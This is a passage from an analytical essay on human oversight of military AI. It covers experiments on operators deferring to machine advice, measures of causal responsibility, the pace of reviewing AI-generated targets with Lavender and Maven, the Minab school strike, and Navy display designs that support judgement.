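The last row covers only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second study, people's final answers in those rounds were less accurate than chance. When the robot agreed, people kept their answers about 98% of the time, so their accuracy barely changed. Averaged over all twelve rounds, the robot's advice, which contained no information, still lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second.

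Participants deferred selectively. In the first study, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs. In both studies, people were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to kill may therefore sway people less than bad advice to hold fire.

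Deferring could even be reasonable, given what the participants believed. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

(0.28 × 0.80) / (0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.20) ≈ 61%,

so this person should change the answer. Participants in the second study did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 out of 5. Their mistake was to believe this, and they had little chance of discovering it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But a robot that was right 80% of the time would have agreed with this person in seven or eight rounds out of twelve, and the random one agreed in six. Hardly anyone could tell those apart.

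The experiment is good evidence that unsure people will trust a machine whose record they can't see. It is much weaker evidence about trained operators who have information of their own, and it included no human adviser for comparison.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues found far less deference in their West Point experiment. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at the academy, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study.

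Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. For the comparison below, they used only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer by looking.

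| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The figures cannot support this. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 of the easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all the rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count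 as having rejected correct advice. Measuring aversion would require looking only at people whose first answer was wrong.

The same problem makes the rates of following wrong advice too low, because an AI could not mislead someone who had already made the same mistake. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 77% of the cadets' rounds and 52% of the public's. Cadets would have switched to the wrong answer in roughly 11% of those cases and the public in 35%. These estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is larger than it looks.

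The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The two groups took the test three years apart, and in between many people used an AI chatbot for the first time. The cadets also knew more about AI: 14% answered both factual questions about it correctly, compared with about 0.3% (25 of 9,000) in the nine-country study. Most importantly, the cadets were better at the task. With only two possible answers, a score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that training matters more than design.

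The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. But in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label, which is a good habit only if the label is accurate.

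These percentages are uncertain. In the text, Kahn and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but their tables give 14% and 23%, and they don't explain the difference. The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Why the two experiments disagree

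The results differ partly because the studies calculated their rates differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted changed answers as a share of disagreements, while the 3.9% for cadets is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, regardless of whether the AI was right or contradicted anyone. The rough estimates of 11% and 35% allow a closer comparison, and by that measure the public in the aircraft task look much more like the people who followed the random robot, though still less deferential.

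The rest of the gap probably depends mostly on what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, people who were unsure could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished, so people could not look at it again. People who judged aircraft had also practised five times and learned each time whether they were right, while those who judged drone targets practised once, with a robot programmed to agree with them.

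The robot's manner seems to have mattered less. In the second drone study, participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid that talked and argued, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict as text. If the same holds for Cummings's cartoon dog, removing it would change few decisions.

An officer with a track on the screen is in an intermediate position. The symbol does not show the shape of the aircraft's wings, but the officer can check the aircraft's altitude, radio it or ask another ship. The contrast between the experiments therefore somewhat supports Hew's demand that commanders be able to check what a symbol stands for. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither team varied the opportunity to check while keeping everything else the same.

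### Machine advice and human advice

People may defer to machines simply because they defer to advice from any source. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice. Members of the public did so in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group.

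*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a question of values. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths.

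After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers.

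This deference differs from trusting a machine to recognise a symbol, because the robot had no better view of the facts and the cadets let it influence how they weighed civilian lives against soldiers' lives. But a human adviser influenced them just as much, so the finding doesn't give a reason to prefer a human staff officer's moral advice to a machine's. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they were asked repeatedly. With only 21 cadets in the group advised by a human, the study could have missed a modest difference between the advisers.

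Even if a machine is no more persuasive than a person, one program can give the same advice to every crew that uses it. If it weighs civilian casualties in an odd way, the effects could reach a whole army rather than the single headquarters that a staff officer with odd views would affect.

### Feeling responsible with one option or several

People feel less responsible when a machine removes their other options, but not simply because they follow its advice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Don't blame me*, a study of 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The participants watched ten short videos of the drone in difficulty, for example in bad weather. They had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one.

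In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it. Those with one available action felt much less responsible than everyone else. A standard conversion of the test result suggests that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect. People with one option also felt less able to have prevented or foreseen the crash. The researchers found no significant difference between two, four and six options.

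The crash was unavoidable in every group, but people with two or more options felt more responsible for it than people with one. The appearance of a choice was enough to increase their sense of responsibility, and a designer could create that appearance by adding a second useless button. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that an operator who has only these does not provide real oversight.

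The experiment is also relevant to prompts that only let the user approve or reject an action. Participants given one action formally had two choices, because they could reject it. They rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A captain who can only approve a shot or do nothing while a missile approaches may also feel that there is just one option.

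It is unclear who, if anyone, gained the responsibility that these participants felt they had lost. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. The participants with one option, who felt least responsible, also decided faster and made better choices than the others.

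Nobody died in this simulation, and the participants were not trained operators. Faas and colleagues cite *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences people's decisions when the choices are morally harder.

There is some evidence from civilian life that people can behave worse when they delegate to a machine. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports on thirteen experiments with more than 8,000 people, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the other person significantly less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. This fits Cummings's account of the moral buffer. But these people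 chose to involve the AI and could gain by it. An officer seldom chooses the ship's software and has no money at stake, though the relief of not having to decide might be incentive enough.

### Holding operators to account

If a weaker sense of responsibility makes people careless, a stronger one might make them check more. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began testing this in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that people using an imperfect decision aid made errors of both omission and commission. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tried social accountability as a remedy in two groups of people and, as their title suggests, reported that it helped. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, also credits a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier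 and Burdick with finding that accountability improves performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this remedy on professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance, but those who reported that they already felt accountable for it did better.

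One explanation is that professional pilots know they will have to answer for a crash, so an experimenter's reminder adds little. Another is that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling itself may not prevent the errors. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that Arkin's responsibility adviser would help, since trained officers might type their names without becoming any more careful. Wilkins also observes that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

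### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

An operator can feel fully responsible for a result that the machine all but decided. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much the person actually contributed. It uses *entropy*, which in information theory measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

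*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

Let *Y* be the machine's output, such as "target" or "not a target", and let *Z* be what is finally done, such as firing or holding fire. The person's share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once they know the machine's output. The person's share is 0 if the output fully determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if it doesn't help predict this at all.

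Suppose a machine labels half of all tracks as targets, and an officer follows the label, whichever it is, 99% of the time. Over many tracks the officer fires at half of them, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits,

and the officer's share is about 8%. The same calculation for other officers gives:

| How often the officer follows the label | The officer's share |
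|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

An officer who overrules the machine one time in ten therefore has almost half of the causal responsibility, while one who never overrules it has none, even if every shot requires that officer's consent.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility a perfectly rational operator should have, which depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from things that resemble them. If the machine is more than twice as good by their measure of sensitivity, the person's share should fall below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, close to zero. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be futile, because the human may have a formal role but almost no effect. In their model, if time is not a factor, it makes no difference whether the system waits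 for consent or fires unless vetoed.

People whose values differ from the designers' are an exception. An officer who puts far more weight on not hitting civilians than the designers did should rely less on the machine's labels, even if the machine is much better at recognising targets. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, such a difference in values raises the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

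People keep a larger share of the responsibility than they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. The students judged from the length of a bar whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The bars were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the others. Each student worked with one light that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time.

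| | Best share in theory | Actual share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor light | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, good light | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, poor light | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good light | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students with the hard task and the good light relied on their own judgement much too often, and would have done better to obey the light every time. The opposite happened in the drone studies. The students saw after every item whether they had been right, and had fifty practice rounds with each light before the ones that counted. Feedback may protect people from trusting a bad machine, but it did not stop these students from relying too much on their own judgement.

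The students' sense of having contributed fell as the light improved, as Cummings's example of doctors and the APACHE scoring system would suggest. But most of the questions were about how much the students had relied on the light, not how guilty they would feel about a mistake. When the researchers asked whether a person using the machine "remains responsible" for the process, average agreement fell from 5.9 to 5.0 or 4.3 with the better light, but never below the middle of the scale.

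### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's duties, legal liability and moral responsibility, and they measure only causal responsibility. Their measure counts departures from the machine's output, whatever the reason for them. The officer in the last row of the table, who tosses a coin to decide whether to fire, therefore has a share of 100% without exercising any judgement. An officer who studies every track carefully, and agrees with the machine 99% of the time because both are usually right, has a share of only 8%.

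Two officers who always follow the label both have a causal share of zero, but they can also deserve very different degrees of blame. The first has another sensor that would expose many of the machine's errors, but never looks at it. The second has no other source of information and has good reason to think the machine reliable. If the machine causes a wrongful death, only the first officer has neglected a duty. Discovering that a programmer was careless doesn't make that neglect any less serious, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

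A further limitation is that the share is an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single shooting. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two measures for single events. One estimates how far the person's belief about the situation came from their own observations and how far from the machine. The other scores how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew:

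reasonableness = *e*^(expected value of the chosen action) / *e*^(expected value of the best action).

The best action scores 1. If the expected value was 3 for holding fire and 2 for firing, an officer who fired would score *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. The score depends heavily on the units. If an investigator rated the same actions at 30 and 20, the officer's score would be almost zero. An inquiry would have to agree on a scale for lives lost before it could use the formula, and much of the argument after a shooting is about that scale.

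Separating the two measures is still right, as one of Douer and Meyer's examples shows. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether they should have had to, since fraud-detection systems also raise many false alarms. If 39 of the last 40 warnings had been false, ignoring the next one might have been reasonable, even though the decision was entirely the bank's.

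## Does approval at high speed still count as judgement?

Whether a choice was reasonable depends partly on what the person had time to find out. In an air campaign against buildings, headquarters sets that time by deciding how many targets go on the list and how many people check them. Software that finds targets can change both numbers.

An analyst who builds the case for a target by hand, over hours or days, usually learns its weak points along the way. A target-generating system instead searches the data and proposes people or places in bulk, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewer starts from a finished proposal and has to work out what might be wrong with it.

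Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that most earlier technology either informed a human decision or carried one out, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". The claim about AI is too strong for a system that needs a person's approval, unless that person has no time to disagree.

Approval at high speed can still be judgement. An experienced officer may need only seconds to recognise a tank in an open field. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer could have found a good reason to reject the target, if there was one, and would then have rejected it. A long list makes reviewers less likely to find such a reason, and pressure to get through the list makes them less likely to act on it.

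### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli army has used two such programs in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Kahn and colleagues describe them as decision support systems that generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that a new machine, which reporters have identified as Gospel, produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, compared with about 50 a year that the army had produced in Gaza before then.

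The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will miss almost every case in which the program has picked the wrong man.

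The army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, also think the early stories about reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

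If they are right, much of the moral judgement went into setting that level of confidence. In an invented example, a program scores people by how likely they are to be combatants. With a strict threshold it lists 1,000 people, including 50 civilians, and with a looser one it lists 3,000, including 450 civilians. A commander who loosens the threshold leaves the same reviewers with a third of the time for each person and nine times as many mistakes to find.

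It is well established that the Israeli army used software to help find targets on a large scale, but how long people spent checking the results is still in dispute. The officers could describe only the work they saw, and the army's statement describes what its rules required. Logs of the reviews would be better evidence than either account.

### Maven

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It uses computer vision to pick out objects in images and combines the results with other intelligence. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

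Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, though accounts of their role differ. Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and rank targets in Iran. A New York Times article, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude does not directly create targets.

Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They call the larger group support staff, and many of them presumably fetched, copied and passed on information. A computer can do that work without replacing anyone's judgement, so the comparison does not mean that 20 people now do the thinking of 2,000. But people who handle a file sometimes notice that something in it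 is wrong, and a staff of 20 has fewer chances to do so.

American forces relied on Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers used it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

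### What fits into 14.4 minutes

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a twelve-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day. If the list has 1,000 targets, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each.

Now suppose a thorough review consists of five checks, done in this order:

- reading the proposal and looking at the image (1 minute)
- finding out how old the information is and where it came from (2 minutes)
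- searching public maps and records for signs of civilian use (4 minutes)
- comparing a current satellite image with an older one (6 minutes)
- estimating who will be there at the time of the strike, and weighing the harm to them against the military gain (10 minutes)

The whole review takes 23 minutes. The number of checks that reviewers can finish falls quickly as the list grows:

| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Checks that fit |
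|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.8 | All five |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | The first four |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | The first three |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | Only reading the proposal |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | Only reading the proposal |

At 1,000 targets a day, the reviewers already have no time to make the proportionality judgement the law requires. If breaks and handovers take up a quarter of the twelve-hour shift, each target gets 10.8 minutes, which is no longer enough for the satellite comparison. If two people must review every target independently, each reviewer has half as long per target.

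Even the full 23 minutes would not cover everything. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with the law, and a policy adviser then considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still anger a community whose information the army depends on, or divide a coalition. The policy adviser therefore needs knowledge of local politics that a target file may not contain.

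The few reported figures are for much faster work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an American targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study, the source of Kahn and colleagues' staffing figures, describes a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour for the 18th Airborne Corps, including decisions to dismiss a target.

| Reported pace | Time for each target |
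|---|---|
| One officer without Maven, 30 an hour | 2 minutes |
| The same officer with Maven, 80 an hour | 45 seconds |
| The corps's goal of 1,000 an hour, if 20 people shared the work equally | 72 seconds |
| One Israeli officer's account of Lavender, which the army disputes | 20 seconds |

These figures may not cover the whole review. An officer who approves a target in 45 seconds may be relying on colleagues who spent an hour on it, and making only a final check. But if everyone earlier in the process also assumed that somebody else had checked, those 45 seconds may be the only review the target gets. Reviews were also rushed before Maven. At two minutes a target, the officer working without it would not have had time for even the first two checks.

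### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media have said that 168 people died, most of them children (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". The Pentagon had not released its findings by 17 September, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

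Old data is the failure with the most evidence behind it. According to Just Security's summary of press reports, the core finding of the military's preliminary inquiry was a targeting error caused by outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps records on potential targets. The agency had described the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2026 part of it was a school, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been among the agency's top priorities. The Decoder, citing other press reports, adds that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

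Human review also seems to have failed. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review, and that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

In a later account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike. The two accounts are compatible if the people who saw the alerts did not give final approval, but nobody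 has established that.

Outside bodies have judged the failure against the legal duty to take precautions. In March, Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. American officials had not responded to its requests for information.

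No published finding attributes the strike to AI. The military's investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and Semafor's sources blamed people. But until the Pentagon releases its findings, outsiders cannot rule out that software contributed, for example by ranking the site high enough for the first day's list.

If CNN's sources are right, the officers ignored the machine's alert rather than trusting the machine too much. As with the warnings at UBS, this could have become a habit if the alert appeared on a large share of the targets. But unlike a fraud alarm, which can be false, an alert that the data is old may be correct every time, whether or not the place has changed.

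Checking might not have taken long. Suppose 400 targets on a list have old records, and about four of them have since become civilian sites. If reviewers ignore the alerts, those sites will stay on the list. Comparing new and old satellite images for all 400, at six minutes each, takes 40 hours of work, or two hours for a team of 20. These numbers are again invented, and new images may not always be available, but a two-hour delay would rarely matter for a base that had been in the same place for years.

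Speed can explain only part of what happened at Minab. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. So the record was probably wrong long before there was any time pressure, and a reviewer could have studied it for an hour without finding the mistake, because only a newer source could have revealed it. The tempo of the campaign matters mostly at the last step, where someone had to decide whether checking a newer source was worth the delay.

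### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems argue that machines can do the routine work and leave people more time for hard cases. If 900 of the 1,000 targets in the example are easy, such as isolated radar sites, and need only the first two checks, those checks take 2,700 minutes in total. That leaves 11,700 minutes for the other 100 targets, or almost two hours each, which is a far better use of the time than giving every target 14.4 minutes.

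Critics expect commanders to use the saved time to attack more targets. If the list grows to 4,000 with the same proportion of hard cases, the 3,600 easy ones take 10,800 minutes. That leaves 9 minutes for each of the 400 hard ones, less than the 14.4 minutes every target got before anyone sorted them.

Sorting also depends on accurate records. The site at Minab was listed as a naval base, so it would probably have gone into the easy pile. The second check would have shown the record was old, but this helps only if the reviewer then moves the target to the hard pile and somebody looks at it again.

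Critics made their case to Congress on 16 September 2026. Witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were apparently speaking to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The notice for its hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses:

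- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender into its record. None of the five represented the Pentagon or a targeting software company, so the hearing did little to test the defenders' argument.

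Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's case at a Senate hearing in the spring. He said that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and named "targeting cycles" among the things it improves, as quoted in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The argument for speed is serious, because a missile launcher that stays on a waiting list for a day may fire before anyone attacks it, and the people it kills count as much as those killed by a mistaken strike. But the argument is strongest for targets that can move or are about to fire, and it does not explain why anyone needed to approve a fixed naval base quickly.

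Defenders can also point out that software can speed up the checks. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. In the invented example, this would remove most of the four-minute search for each target. Such a comparison might well have caught the school, since public information showed it was there. But CNN's sources describe a platform that already displayed alerts, so another flag would help only if officers had the time and the orders to act on it.

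Reviewers' time also depends on staffing and priorities. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, and Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office in 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). Shortly after the war began, he criticised "stupid rules of engagement". Nobody has shown that a larger office would have saved the school. Still, a department that meant to use the time it saved to protect civilians would have had reason to keep the staff who specialised in that work. On this evidence, the critics' prediction looks more likely for the Iran campaign, though the evidence falls well short of proof.

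### Records that would decide it

The two sides make different predictions about what reviewers do as software finds more targets. Three kinds of record would test them:

| Record | If the saved time goes to hard cases | If the saved time becomes more targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each target | Rises for doubtful targets | Falls as the list grows |
| Share of targets rejected | Stays in line with the program's error rate | Falls below the error rate |
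| Reasons for rejection | Often civilian use, old data or conflicting sources | Mostly duplicates or a lack of available weapons |

A low rejection rate means little unless the program's error rate is also known. If a program is right 99% of the time, careful reviewers should reject about 1% of its proposals. If it is right 60% of the time, reviewers who reject 1% are approving nearly all its mistakes. Accuracy as low as 60% is plausible. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those numbers are old, and identifying an object in an image is only one part of choosing a target, so they are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran. An auditor would need to find the current error rate by having other people thoroughly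 recheck a random sample of the targets that reviewers approved.

Review time is also easy to misread. A reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes while answering the phone, or reject an obvious mistake in five seconds. It would be more useful to record which sources the reviewer opened, how old the newest one was, and whether anyone answered an alert before the strike. Investigators would also need to separate mobile targets from fixed ones, since a short review is easier to justify for a launcher than for a building.

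Congress could ask for these records. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. For Minab, the most revealing questions would be who saw the alerts, how many other targets carried the same alert that day, and how often anyone stopped to get a new picture.

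## Do the alternative designs protect judgement?

Keeping records of strikes can show afterwards that reviewers had no room to judge, but it doesn't give them that room. Designers and philosophers have proposed a replacement for each suspect feature. The proposed displays have the best evidence, because the US Navy built a set in the 1990s and tested it with experienced officers. Most of the other designs have not been built or have been tested only in other kinds of work.

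| Suspect feature | Proposed replacement | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| A display that shows a bare label | History of the track, with evidence for and against the label | Eight expert US Navy teams in a simulated command centre |
| A yes-or-no prompt | A third option, to wait or ask | None known |
| An all-or-none switch | Defaults that differ by threat | In service on ships, but without a controlled comparison |
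| Advice that appears before the user has thought | A prompt to judge first | Civilians planning meals, and vets reading X-rays |
| A single recommendation | Several options, with the choice left to people | None known |
| A function that acts without anyone deciding the case | Limits and hand-overs arranged beforehand | Eight soldiers with an unarmed robot in virtual reality |

### Displays that show change and doubt

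McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who describe a training system that came out of the Navy's programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), trace the programme to incidents involving the USS Vincennes and the USS Stark. The Vincennes fired at an airliner. The Stark, a frigate, failed to defend itself in 1987 against an Iraqi jet, whose two missiles killed 37 sailors. A display that simply made crews slower to fire might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Stark.

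*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that existing systems served experienced decision-makers poorly in the early tests, and that the officers periodically lost track of the situation. The researchers used a laboratory whose six workstations simulated an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, and varied how busy and how ambiguous each scenario was.

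The team then built a prototype around two ways such officers naturally think. They recognise a situation as similar to one they know, or they construct an explanation and check whether the facts fit it. One of the prototype's six modules plotted an aircraft's current and past positions by altitude and distance from the ship, so that officers could see at a glance whether it was climbing or descending. Another listed the evidence for and against an assessment and the assumptions behind it.

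Eight expert teams worked through scenarios with their current system alone or with the prototype added. The study focused mainly on the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

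This is good evidence that a better display can help people do exactly this job, although eight teams is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because none of the three measures shows whether the prototype made teams less likely to shoot at an airliner. The Stark's crew needed to take more defensive action, but the Vincennes's crew needed a reason to hold fire.

The programme also found that new training improved performance under stress, and planned a final experiment combining the training with the displays. Testing only the combination would show whether it works, but not how much each part contributes. The displays were still under study ten years after the Vincennes disaster, when Schmorrow (1998) examined their usability in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*.

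A display of this kind might have shown the Vincennes's crew the following at 10:22, when Flight 655 was 20 miles away. The layout is invented, but the facts come from the inquiry:

| Evidence | Source | Age | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military reply, code 1100 | A crew member's reading of a control unit, never attached to this track | About 2 minutes | Fighter |
| "F-14" tag | Another crew member, relying on the reading above | Under 2 minutes | Nothing new |
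| Civilian reply, code 6760 | Transponder, attached to this track | Current | Airliner |
| Climb from 4,000 to 10,000 feet | Ship's radar | Last 3 minutes | Not a diving attack |
| No electronic emissions | Ship's receivers | Current | Weak evidence against a fighter |

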